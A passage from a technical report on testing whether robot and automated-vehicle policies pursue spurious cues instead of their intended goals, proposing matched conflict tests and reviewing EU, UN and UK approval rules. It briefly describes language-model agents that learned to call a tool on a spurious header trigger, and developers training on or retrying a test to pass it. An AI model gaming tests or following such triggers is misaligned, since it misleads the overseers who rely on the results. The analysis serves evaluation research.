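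Scrubbing eliminated π₀'s wrong-task attempts, but about half of all its attempts then failed in some other way. For π₀.₅, scrubbing did not work in one of three training runs, in which about 90% of attempts were still at the wrong task.

The researchers also tested a real arm that had to place a cup on the left or right. In training, the cup's colour and a towel in the background both matched the instructed side. When the researchers broke this match, one version of SmolVLA followed the cues in all 40 trials, but after scrubbing it followed the instruction in all 40. This is the study's strongest physical result, but it comes from one training run per condition. The researchers also chose the strength of scrubbing partly by how well it worked on mismatched cues in simulation, so the gains may be smaller where developers can't test for the cue in advance.

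## How would a test measure capability and goal separately?

A test can measure capability and goal separately if it moves the cue away from the goal and records where the robot ends up, as well as whether it succeeded. Researchers have already used most parts of such a test in games, simulated navigation and experiments with robot arms. The procedure below combines them for the delivery robot. It is a proposal and would need its own trial before anyone relied on it.

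1. The tester lists cues that usually accompanied the right door in training, such as the lamp, a doormat or a position at the end of the corridor.
2. For each cue, the tester builds matched cases with the same building, starting point and job. The lamp shines over the right door in one case, shines over another door in the next, and is off in the last.
3. In every run, the tester records whether the robot stopped at the goal, at the cue or at neither.
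4. The tester estimates how often a robot that ignored the lamp would stop under it by chance.
5. The tester reports the results for each kind of case separately.

### Building matched cases

Matched cases limit the possible explanations for a change in behaviour. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved only the cheese in copies of one maze, so neither the walls nor the starting point could explain the different results.

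A tester can also create a conflict by changing the job while keeping the scene the same. *LIBERO-CF*, a benchmark introduced in *When Vision Overrides Language*, does this with 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. Each task gives a new instruction in a familiar scene that usually still contains the object from the training task. For the delivery robot, the lamp would stay over 209 while the job changed from 209 to 214.

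The cases also have to be equally difficult. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a planner that scored 84% or 8% on the same 50 episodes, with the same network weights, depending on how the researchers constructed the goals. The average starting distance to the goal was about 46 units in the easier version and about 136 in the harder one, where the planner mostly failed despite having three times as many steps. If door 214 were much further from the start than door 209, a robot might miss it for reasons unrelated to the lamp. The tester should therefore make the goal the nearer door in half of the conflict cases.

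The test should also run each conflict in both directions, first with the parcel for 214 and the lamp over 209, then with the rooms swapped. A robot that always went to 214 would pass the first arrangement and fail the second. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), which tests how robot policies use their memory, checks both directions of each pair for this reason. A good average can hide pairs in which the policy succeeds in only one direction.

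The lamp-off case tests whether the robot can find the right door from its number. If it can't, its failures in conflict cases may come from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. *When Vision Overrides Language* includes a similar check. When the researchers removed the training-task objects from one group of scenes, average success across three VLAs rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar objects had been drawing the arms away from the requested ones, but the arms still failed 60% of the time without them, so much of the problem was probably a lack of skill.

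### Recording where the robot ends up

*LIBERO-CF* counts how often a policy completes the requested task and how often it completes the training task instead. The last column below shows how often it completed neither, assuming that no attempt completed both.

| Model | Requested task (%) | Training task (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 | 21.0 |
| π₀ | 9.6 | 45.0 | 45.4 |
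| π₀.₅ | 13.2 | 60.9 | 25.9 |

A success rate would show only the first column, where all three models look incompetent. The second column shows that they could often complete a task, but not the one in the instruction.

The tester has to define what counts as arrival before the test begins. The researchers also counted which objects the gripper touched, and in one group of tasks π₀ touched the requested object in 70.9% of attempts and the training object in 37.1%. These figures add up to 108%, so π₀ must have touched both objects in at least 8% of attempts. For the delivery robot, the first door where it stops for five seconds could count as its destination.

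Some published scoring methods lose this information. Xing and colleagues had people watch videos of their robot and give 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. This separates the shortcut from skill, but an average of 0.5 could mean that the robot took the shortcut half the time or that its behavior was ambiguous every time. Counting how often each score was given would distinguish these cases.

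*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) records the first error from which a robot could not recover. π₀.₅ failed in 125 of 150 trials. In 86 of those failures, this error was choosing a wrong or random target, and in only one was it a failed grasp. The robot could evidently grasp, but we can't tell whether it was consistently following a cue or guessing, because wrong and random targets are counted together.

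*GG-Nav* (2026) automatically sorts failed navigation runs into five stages: exploring, identifying the target, keeping track of it, reaching it and stopping in the right place. If the target never enters the camera's view, the run counts as an exploration failure. These rules help diagnose a lack of skill, but they could misclassify a robot that drives straight to the lamp in another corridor and so never sees door 214. The tester should check whether the robot arrived at the cue before applying them.

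A robot that gets stuck in the lobby may never see the lamp. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which changes a scene while a robot arm is working in it, scores every run but also reports how often the change took place and the policy received a new view. A navigation test could likewise report how often the lamp came into view. Otherwise, a policy could appear unaffected by the cue only because the robot rarely got near the lamp.

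The chance baseline works like the invisible coin in CoinRun. The tester turns the lamp off, sends the robot to 214 and counts how often it stops at 209 anyway. The effect of the lamp is then

P(stop at 209 | lamp over 209) − P(stop at 209 | lamp off).

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same subtraction to language-model agents that learned to call a software tool whenever a question began with a certain header. The researchers asked each question with and without the header and compared how often the agents called the tool.

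### Two policies and a misleading average

Suppose a company has to choose between two policies. When the lamp hangs over the right door, policy A reaches that door in 95% of runs. In conflict cases, where the lamp hangs elsewhere, it stops under the lamp in 85% of runs, at the right door in 10% and at neither in 5%. Policy B reaches the right door in 94% of runs in both situations.

If q is the share of conflict cases in the test, policy A's average success rate is

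0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.10 × q = 0.95 − 0.85q.

| Share of conflict cases | Policy A (%) | Policy B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 94 |
| 1% | 94.15 | 94 |
| 10% | 86.5 | 94 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 94 |

With 1% conflict cases, A has the better average, although it nearly always follows the lamp. The ranking changes when conflict cases make up about 1.2% of the test (0.01 / 0.85). The result therefore depends on how often the test happens to separate the lamp from the door, which the company may not have measured.

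Running more ordinary tests doesn't help. The company would need about 390,000 runs per policy to distinguish 94.15% from 94% at 5% significance and 80% power, and the result would make it more confident in the wrong policy.

Including a larger share of conflict cases corrects the ranking but doesn't show why A fails. Another policy, C, could also succeed in 95% of agreeing cases but, in conflict cases, reach the goal in 10%, the cue in 5% and neither in 85%. C would then have the same success rate as A for every value of q. But A reaches one of the two doors in 95% of conflict cases, so it has kept its skill, while C reaches one in only 15%.

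If A and C each stop at 209 in 1% of runs with the lamp off, the lamp raises that rate by 84 percentage points for A but only 4 for C. The company should change what A pursues, but for C it should first find out what prevents it from navigating.

### How many conflict trials are enough?

A test can quickly show that policy A follows the lamp. The probability that policy A avoids the lamp in all three independent conflict trials is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. It takes far more trials to show that a better policy rarely follows the lamp.

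Suppose the robot makes no wrong arrivals, meaning stops at the cue, in n independent conflict trials. The 95% upper bound on its rate of wrong arrivals, p, is the value at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 300, p is 0.99%, or approximately 3/n. One wrong arrival would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester would need 473 trials in total, with no other wrong arrivals, to bring it back below 1%.

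*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to traffic deaths. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate in 2013, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred vehicles about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

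Waiting for conflict cases to occur naturally causes a similar problem. If the lamp hangs over the wrong door in 1% of jobs, collecting 300 conflict trials takes about 300 / 0.01 = 30,000 runs. Building the cases deliberately takes 300. The shorter test measures the rate of wrong deliveries within conflict cases, so the tester must multiply it by how often those cases occur to estimate the overall rate. If they occur in 1% of jobs, a bound of 1% within conflict cases gives a bound of about 0.01% across all jobs. But if a new office park has misplaced lamps in half its buildings, the overall bound for the same robot rises to 0.5%.

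Testing ten cues with 300 trials each gives a separate 95% bound for each cue, not 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold. To get that joint confidence, a tester could require 99.5% confidence for each cue, which takes 528 trials per cue without a failure. Combining cues in the same trial, with the lamp over 209, a doormat at 211 and the parcel for 214, may reduce the number of trials, but the cues could interfere with one another.

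### Comparison with other statistical tests

Researchers often report too little information for this kind of calculation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 gave the number of trials behind a reported rate. Ninety-eight stated a criterion for success, but no two used the same one.

Better statistical methods exist for evaluating policies. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, calculate a lower bound on a policy's performance from a small number of trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test that compares two policies and determines during testing whether more trials are needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to measures other than success or failure, which could include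 partial progress.

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a conventional test needs about 356 independent trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 0.6 and 0.7. The survey also describes a sequential test that reduced the number of trials by up to 32%.

But all these methods compare policies on situations that have already been chosen. If conflict cases made up 1% of the trials, even a perfect statistical comparison would rank policy A above policy B. The matched-case procedure addresses which situations to include and which outcomes to count. A tester could then apply STEP to arrivals at the goal in conflict cases only, where A and B differ so much that a few trials should be enough to tell them apart.

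Paired cases also allow a simple comparison, called McNemar's test, that uses only the pairs with different outcomes. In the planner experiment above, 39 episodes succeeded only with the easier goals and one succeeded only with the harder ones. The test statistic is

(|39 − 1| − 1)² / (39 + 1) = 34.2,

which would be extremely unlikely if the choice of goals made no difference. For the delivery robot, the same calculation could compare success with the lamp over the right door and over the wrong one.

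### What the bound does not cover

A bound of 1% applies only to the cue the tester moved and to the kinds of buildings in the test. It doesn't cover the doormat, a new type of lamp or a dark corridor where the door numbers are hard to read. *Physical AI* also warns that such bounds don't establish robustness to distribution shift.

It also assumes that the trials are independent. If the robot made 300 runs in one corridor, it might repeat the same behaviour every time, and the tester would have learned little about other corridors. With m runs per building and a correlation r between runs in the same building, a common approximation for the number of independent trials is

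n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

If the tester makes ten runs in each of 30 buildings and the correlation between runs in the same building is 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1% to about 5%. For a claim about new buildings, testing 300 buildings once each is better than testing 30 buildings ten times each.

Testing each situation only once also has a drawback, because it can't show whether the policy would repeat its success. *RoboSeed* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its results for a robot policy, which was run once on each of 10,030 variations of simulated tasks. The tester could run most cases once and repeat a smaller sample to measure how consistently the policy succeeds.

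The bound also applies to only one trained network, since retraining with a different random seed may produce a different goal. A policy that never left the lobby would make no wrong arrivals, because its runs would end at neither door. The tester must therefore also report arrivals at the goal.

### Looking for cues nobody listed

The greatest weakness of the procedure is its first step. If nobody thinks of the lamp, nobody moves it.

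One response is to change many features of a task at once and see what makes the model fail. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven features of simulated robot-arm tasks, including the camera angle, lighting and background. Modest changes to some of these features cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions had little effect, but further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely.

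Stable behaviour isn't always a good sign, because a robot should ignore a new lamp but respond to a new door number. A test therefore has to include both changes that should alter the robot's behaviour and changes that shouldn't. If a stress test records only whether the robot succeeded, a failure could mean that it lost its skill or that it followed a spurious cue. Recording where the robot went would help distinguish the two.

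A tester can run the regret-based search described earlier on a finished policy instead of changing features at random. The search could find a misplaced lamp that nobody had listed, if the simulator can draw one and the algorithm searches well. The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for training weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the worst case. High regret can also result from a lack of skill, so someone still has to examine each failure. Because the algorithm selects for bad cases, the share of failures it finds does not measure how often they would occur in use.

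*StressDream* (2026) instead uses a video world model, a network that predicts what a camera would see after a robot takes certain actions. It steers the model's predictions towards failure, which might suggest dangers that no engineer had written into a simulator. But the method sometimes predicted failure for recorded runs that had succeeded. The researchers argue that some of those runs may have been risky and succeeded by luck. That is plausible, but it makes false alarms hard to count, and a tester would have to recreate the predicted failures to find out which were real.

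Removing inputs requires fewer guesses about individual cues. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested three VLAs on LIBERO without any instructions:

| Model | With instructions (%) | Without instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 18.5 |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9 | 51.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT could often infer the task from the scene. But on the group of tasks that all shared one scene, it succeeded only 10% of the time without instructions and 97.9% with them, so it did use the instructions when the scene didn't identify the task. Its high average success without instructions therefore shows a weakness in the test as well as in the model.

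Removing an input can't show which feature of the remaining inputs the policy follows. If the delivery robot still reached the right door without its job number, the tester would know that something else identified the door, but not whether it was the lamp or the doormat. A policy may also fail only because it never saw blank inputs in training.

Inspecting a network's internals could narrow this down, as it did for the maze agent and its cheese channels, but the person inspecting has to know what to look for. Checks of this kind can also pass for the wrong reason. Guo and colleagues ran into this while developing CADET, which removes detected objects from a driving planner's input. After a repair, their obvious measure of stability gave every planner a perfect score, because the repair had already hidden the objects that the measure would remove and left nothing to test. They replaced it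 with measures whose choice of objects did not depend on the repair.

Even together, these methods will probably miss some cues, so a company would also need to monitor the robot in use. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour or a lack of progress on the task. Policy A might not trigger a consistency monitor, because it drives to the lamp smoothly and consistently. A progress monitor could catch it, but only if the monitor can identify the right door without relying on the lamp.

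### When developers train on the test

Once a test is public, developers can add its cases to their training data. If the company trains its robot with lamps over random doors, the robot may learn to read door numbers, as intended. But if a doormat still marks the right door in every building, the robot may learn to follow the doormat instead, and it would pass the lamp test with the wrong goal.

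A high score on LIBERO can depend on familiar test conditions because the tests use the same tasks as the training demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) introduced the altered tasks that π₀ failed completely, and it attributes such failures to memorized movements and layouts.

*RoboSeed* reports a newer, less extreme result. A policy called ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the variations in *LIBERO-Plus*, without extra training on those variations. This is evidence that a policy trained only on the standard tasks can cope with many changes. It scored 83.86% when the wording of the instructions changed, but *RoboSeed* cautions that this doesn't show the policy understands all such changes. If a later policy trains on these variations, a similar score will be weaker evidence of how it handles unpublished changes.

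A tester could publish the method but keep the test cases secret. It could also hold back whole types of cue, so that developers who train on misplaced lamps still have to pass a test with misplaced doormats. However, outside researchers can't check whether secret cases are fair, and developers learn something about the cases from every failed attempt.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of passing even if the developer learns nothing from them. A policy that follows the lamp in exactly 1% of conflict cases has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a wrong arrival. If the developer can take the test ten times and submit only the best result, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. The tester should therefore register every attempt in advance and count them all. The simple bound above doesn't allow for early stopping, but a sequential test can because its calculations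 account for it.

### From the simulator to the road

Building hundreds of conflict cases is much easier in a simulator than in real buildings or on a road, but the results are useful only if the robot would respond the same way to the real cue. A false pass is a particular danger because a robot that doesn't recognize an unrealistic simulated lamp may go to the right door in the test, then follow a real lamp after deployment.

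To check for this, the tester could include a policy known to follow real lamps, perhaps because someone trained it to. If that policy ignores the simulated lamp, the test can't detect the fault it was built to find. The tester should also have a person or a reliable program complete every conflict case to confirm that the door can be reached, because missing an unreachable door isn't evidence of a fault.

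The automatic checks in *LIBERO-MAX* cover part of this. They confirm that each of its 8,000 simulated cases is physically stable, that the relevant objects are visible and that the change alters what the robot sees. The researchers note that the checks don't show whether a scene looks natural to people or whether the task can still be completed. Their human review of feasibility was unfinished when they published the benchmark.

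Physical contact is another source of error. Abuelsamen notes that simulators solve contact only approximately and can let a robot's hand sink into the object it holds. This matters less for a robot that only has to drive to a door, though wheel slip or a delayed brake could still make it miss the door. A test of cues would depend more on realistic lighting, reflections and camera noise.

*When Vision Overrides Language* offers a limited comparison between simulated and real results. It introduces a method that compares a policy's proposed movement with one based on images alone, then exaggerates the difference to give the instruction more influence. In simulation, the stronger version of the method raised π₀.₅'s contact with the requested object by 15.5 percentage points and its task success by 8.5. On real robots, the paper reports average improvements of 9.4% in contact and 17.2% in success.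 The method helped in both settings, but contact improved more than success in simulation and less than success on real robots. Because the tasks differed, this doesn't measure the simulator's accuracy, but it is a reason not to assume that a rate measured in simulation will hold in the real world.

A practical test would repeat a random sample of the simulated cases with the real robot and compare the real and simulated destinations in each case. Thirty real trials with no wrong arrivals would, on their own, show only that the rate of wrong arrivals is probably below about 9.5%. They could still show that the simulator is unreliable if the real robot and the simulated one stopped at different doors in the same cases. For a vehicle, the tester could build some of these cases on a closed track, where a wrong response to a traffic light or a car ahead wouldn't endanger anyone.

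## What do approval rules for vehicles and robots require, and would they catch a wrong goal?

Approval rules for automated vehicles mainly concern the risk of harm. They could catch a wrong goal that makes a vehicle drive dangerously in an official test, but they could easily miss one that affects its driving only when a cue moves. Whether they catch a wrong goal depends largely on who checks the vehicle, when they check it and what evidence the manufacturer has to provide.

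Under type approval, a public authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle, and one certificate covers every vehicle of that type. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the legal standards, and the regulator looks for problems afterwards.

Either system can require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle or robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal commentary, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For the delivery robot, a record of ten thousand successful deliveries under the lamp would be accurate but wouldn't support the claim that the robot heads for the named door. A good reviewer would question that inference.

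### Vehicle rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules take two legal forms.

The first is a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists as No. 185. It belongs to a 1958 agreement that lets manufacturers sell automated vehicles from one member country in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China are not members. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the working party that drafted the rules expected them to enter into force in January 2027.

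The second form is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which does include the United States. It has no direct effect on manufacturers. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must complete its own rulemaking before the rules become enforceable there. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a country that decides it can't adopt the rules must notify the forum in writing and give the reason.

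In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out type approval for automated driving systems in three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport on a fixed "hub-to-hub" route, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers have been able to use a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit first for automated valet parking.

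In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Many of these standards predate automated driving. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a project that evaluated 81 of them for how they apply to new vehicle designs, particularly automated ones. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft UN rules, partly to decide how they might relate to future US action.

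Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The benchmark is a careful and competent human driver. According to IGARR's *Regulatorische Neuigkeiten aus der Automobilbranche*, a consultancy's news page, companies may market a vehicle as self-driving only if it has this authorisation.

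Driver-assistance systems fall under separate rules, even when they steer and brake continuously. According to an explanatory text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, these systems assist but never replace the driver, who remains responsible for control. The driver is therefore supposed to notice if the system follows a spurious cue.

### Rules for robots

The delivery robot would come under the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which lets the manufacturers of many machines assess their own products. An outside body has to assess certain machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour, but only if they perform a safety function.

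The robot's learned policy might not qualify. If a separate laser scanner stops the robot before it hits anyone, the scanner performs the safety function and the policy only decides where to go. The scanner could work perfectly while the robot delivered every parcel to the door under the lamp.

The Machinery Regulation comes close to mentioning goals where it requires designers to ensure that a self-evolving control system doesn't make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. At 209, the robot is still within its movement space. Whether it has gone beyond its task is debatable, because it has delivered a parcel to a door in the right building. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stopped learning before the company sold the robot.

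ISO 13482, the main safety standard for personal care robots, treats wrong autonomous decisions and navigation errors as hazards. The risk assessment could therefore cover a spurious cue if following it might hurt someone, for example by sending the robot towards a staircase. If the cue only made the robot deliver a parcel to the wrong office, that would probably be a matter for the customer's contract.

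### Hazards without a broken part

A policy that follows a spurious cue is working as it was trained to, so a search for broken parts won't reveal the problem. The EU regulation addresses this by distinguishing functional safety from operational safety. Functional safety concerns hazards caused by malfunctions. Operational safety concerns hazards that arise "without system faults", for example because the system misses an object or sunlight interferes with a camera (Article 2, points 29 and 30).

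A wrong goal could fall under either heading. The definition of malfunctioning behaviour includes "unintended behaviour" of a system "with respect to its design intent" (Article 2, point 13), which is a good description of a robot that heads for lamps. But the regulation's failure scenarios concern failed components, and a network that reproduces what it learned hasn't failed in that sense. None of the 35 terms defined in Article 2 distinguishes a system that has lost its skill from one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

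Industry standards cover hazards of this kind in more detail. ISO 21448 addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards caused by the limits of a design rather than by faults. One of its central ideas is the triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off a hazardous reaction. The standard also distinguishes known from unknown hazardous scenarios, and manufacturers are meant to search for the unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The people who assess an EU application must be competent in an earlier version of the standard (Annex III, Part 2, point 7.1).

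A target point far beyond a bend and low sun that blinds a camera both fit this idea of a triggering condition. An engineer can therefore record the target-point shortcut under the standard, but the record wouldn't necessarily show whether the car needs better vision or different training.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends the analysis to training data. An engineer following it should consider what the data cover and what they leave out, which could reveal that a cue always accompanied the right action. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, lists topics a safety case should address, including machine learning and unknown hazards, but doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance. Both standards could lead a careful team to identify the lamp as a spurious cue, but a team that had never thought of it might omit it from an analysis that otherwise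 looks complete.

### A car with the target-point shortcut in the EU process

Suppose a manufacturer seeks EU approval for a shuttle on a hub-to-hub route. Its policy steers straight for the next target point instead of following the lane. On the approved route, the points are close together, so the shuttle stays in its lane. Later, a map update leaves one point far beyond a bend, and the shuttle cuts across the opposing lane to reach it. An authority might interpret some clauses of the approval rules differently than this report does.

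The manufacturer's documents offer the first chance to find the problem. Point 3.3.1 of Annex III, Part 2, requires a list of all inputs with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS [automated driving system] behaviour". For this shuttle, an accurate description would state that the car steers directly towards the target point.

But the manufacturer may not know that. An engineer could write that the target point indicates which road the shuttle should take, because that was the intention. The clause doesn't specify how the manufacturer must determine an input's effect. To write an accurate description, someone would have to move the target point while keeping the road the same and measure how the steering changes.

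The clause would be less useful for a cue inside a camera image. The target point and the car's speed are separate inputs, so each gets its own entry in the list, but a dashboard brake light or a lamp is a small part of an image. The manufacturer could list "front camera" as one variable, explain that it helps the vehicle recognise its surroundings, and never mention the light.

This part of the regulation contains little about training data. It requires manufacturers to document data processing if they use "continuous learning algorithms" (point 3.3), but this shuttle's network stopped learning before the application. An authority could still ask about training under point 3.5.2, which requires evidence of how the manufacturer determined the system's logic.

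The second chance is the hazard analysis, which must cover situations in which the system may create unreasonable risks because it misunderstands its surroundings or controls the vehicle inadequately (point 3.5.5.3). A team that knew of the shortcut could list the distant target point here. The authority can inspect this analysis at the manufacturer's premises, but it assesses the safety concept through "spot checks" (point 3.5.5.4), so it may not read the part about route inputs.

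The manufacturer must also show that the shuttle won't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and "for each of the safety relevant scenarios" (point 3.5.5.4.1). The second requirement prevents a good average from making up for a dangerous scenario, but only if the scenarios separate dangerous cases from safe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of bends have a distant target point and the shuttle leaves its lane in 60% of those, but never elsewhere. The manufacturer would find a lane-departure rate of 0.6% if it treated all bends as one scenario, but 60% for bends with a distant target point if it treated them as a separate scenario.

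### What the tests and records would show

The official track tests include lane keeping, the skill that the shortcut undermines. The shuttle has to stay in its lane at different speeds and on different curves for at least five minutes, including with another vehicle close beside it (Part 3, point 8.1).

The shuttle could still pass, because someone has to give it a map of the test track. If an engineer places target points every few metres along the middle of the lane, steering towards them looks the same as following the road. The regulation allows changes to "map data" for testing, provided that they don't affect the results and the manufacturer documents them (Part 3, point 4). A tester who knew about the shortcut could compare the spacing of the points on the track with their spacing on the route. It would be better to have the shuttle drive the same bend twice with the points in different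 places.

An authority could do this, because it chooses the combinations of test parameters and can request additional scenarios within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. But the regulation's example parameters are speed, lane curvature, and the type and position of obstacles, and they don't include the position of the route points.

Other tests could expose the shortcut by chance. The shuttle must drive through junctions and any roundabouts on its route (point 8.3). The roundabout test is promising because related policies failed at roundabouts in simulation when the target point lay behind the car. The shuttle must also avoid an object that partly blocks the lane (point 8.5). It might steer into the object if the next target point lay inside or just behind it, but might pass the test if the point lay slightly to one side.

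The same tests would be a better check on a different spurious cue, the car ahead. The tester has to run the junction and traffic-light tests both with and without a vehicle in front, so a policy that only follows that vehicle would have to handle the red light alone in one version. But the regulation doesn't require a test where the cue conflicts with the goal, in which the vehicle in front drives through a red light and the shuttle should stop.

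In one test, the vehicle must not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch (point 8.6). This is close to moving an irrelevant object and checking that the behaviour stays the same, but it covers only one kind of object and one reaction.

Simulation would be the easiest place to catch the target-point shortcut, because a program can move the target points on thousands of bends while leaving the road unchanged. The regulation accepts simulation for scenarios that are difficult to create physically, if the manufacturer can show that the results agree with physical tests (Part 2, point 4.2). But a simulation that always generates target points by the same rule would repeat the training conditions.

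After approval, the shuttle has to record certain events, such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures (Annex II, point 9). If it cuts a bend on an empty road, that may not be recorded. The list includes intentional lane crossings, but the vehicle needs to store them only if they occur within 30 seconds before a more serious event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre. It is also doubtful whether the software would label cutting a bend as an intentional crossing.

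If the shuttle hit an oncoming car, the required data would include the time, the location, the reason for the record and the software version, but not the position of the next target point. An investigator could see that the shuttle was in the wrong lane at a certain bend, but would need the manufacturer's data to find out what it was steering towards. The manufacturer must have processes for collecting and analysing data on safety-relevant incidents (Annex III, Part 2, point 5.4), so it may well have kept this information.

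### The same car under the UN rules

The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft has no single performance threshold.

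The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This comparison is useful for the shuttle because such a driver follows the road even when the navigation screen shows a marker beyond the next bend. The safety case might include the claim that the shuttle keeps its lane at least as well as this driver, supported by thousands of hours on the route. A reviewer could reply that the target points were always close together during those hours and request results with the points further apart.

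A good reviewer could therefore expose the shortcut before anyone drove the shuttle on a track, but a poor one could accept the argument because it is long and well organised. The EU regulation requires the lane-keeping test even if nobody has thought of the target point, so the test might reveal the problem by accident.

The UN rules also require evidence that simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A June 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. If a simulator always puts target points close together in the middle of the lane, that would be a limitation worth recording, but the engineers would first have to recognise it.

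How reviewers should apply the human benchmark is less settled. A draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the competent and careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and allows different ways of applying it, without presuming that any is better. University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) also describes the rules as technology neutral. Neutral rules won't become obsolete when manufacturers change their software, but they don't direct reviewers to look for spurious cues, which are a particular problem for learned policies.

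More detailed guidance was still being drafted in 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives September as the date for submitting a revised draft to the working party. The guidance doesn't create new obligations, but it could suggest that a safety case report what happens when each route input changes. An earlier draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes thresholds for the critical occurrences that manufacturers must report. If a threshold requires a crash or a near miss, the UN system could fail to capture a shuttle that cuts bends on empty roads, much as the EU event record could.

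### When the vehicle arrives safely at the wrong place

The delivery robot's failure would be even harder to catch under these vehicle rules, because its driving is safe. The EU regulation defines the driving task as controlling the vehicle in real time, including steering, braking and planning manoeuvres, and excludes "selection of destinations and waypoints" (Article 2, point 4). If separate route software picks the wrong hub and the shuttle drives there safely, the automated driving system has still performed the driving task as the regulation defines it.

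The boundary is less clear for a single network that receives the right destination and goes somewhere else. Taking a turn is part of planning manoeuvres, so a wrong turn arguably belongs to the driving task. But if the turn is lawful and hurts no one, an authority might struggle to name a safety requirement that the shuttle has broken, and the event record has no entry for arriving at the wrong hub.

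Valet parking is an exception, because arriving at the right place is part of the test. Under the European Commission's 2026 amendment, a test has to show that the vehicle can travel from the handover area to "the intended parking space" (Annex V, point 8.2.1.1). The test is more specific about the goal than the performance requirement, which mentions only reaching "a parking space" within the operational design domain (point 3.3.1).

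Even this test could miss a spurious cue. If a green light marked the assigned space in both training and the test, a vehicle that follows the light would pass. The authority would have to request an additional scenario with the light over a different space.

The EU has written an explicit test of whether a vehicle reaches its destination for valet parking, where a mistake usually does little damage. The vehicle is limited to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with obstacles in its path, so a wrong arrival is likely to be a nuisance, such as a car parked in someone else's space.

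### Is the rate of harm enough?

One view is that only the rate of harm should matter to an approver. On this view, if a shuttle injures fewer people than human drivers do, it makes no difference to the public whether the shuttle follows the lane, the target points or something nobody has identified.

This view fits much of the existing law. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manually driven vehicles, and a footnote to Annex II gives an indicative limit of one fatality per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). The view is also practical, because an authority can count injuries without settling what a network's goal is, and researchers still disagree about whether anyone can measure goals objectively. A rule against proxy goals might also ban harmless ones. If a shuttle steers for target points but stays in its lane wherever it operates, withdrawing it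 could leave people with a more dangerous human driver.

On the second view, the approver also needs to know what the vehicle does when a cue and the intended behaviour come apart, because the measured rate may stop being valid. Suppose that a distant target point occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, the shuttle cuts the bend in 90% of those cases, and one such manoeuvre in 10,000 kills someone. These numbers are invented, but they give a rate of

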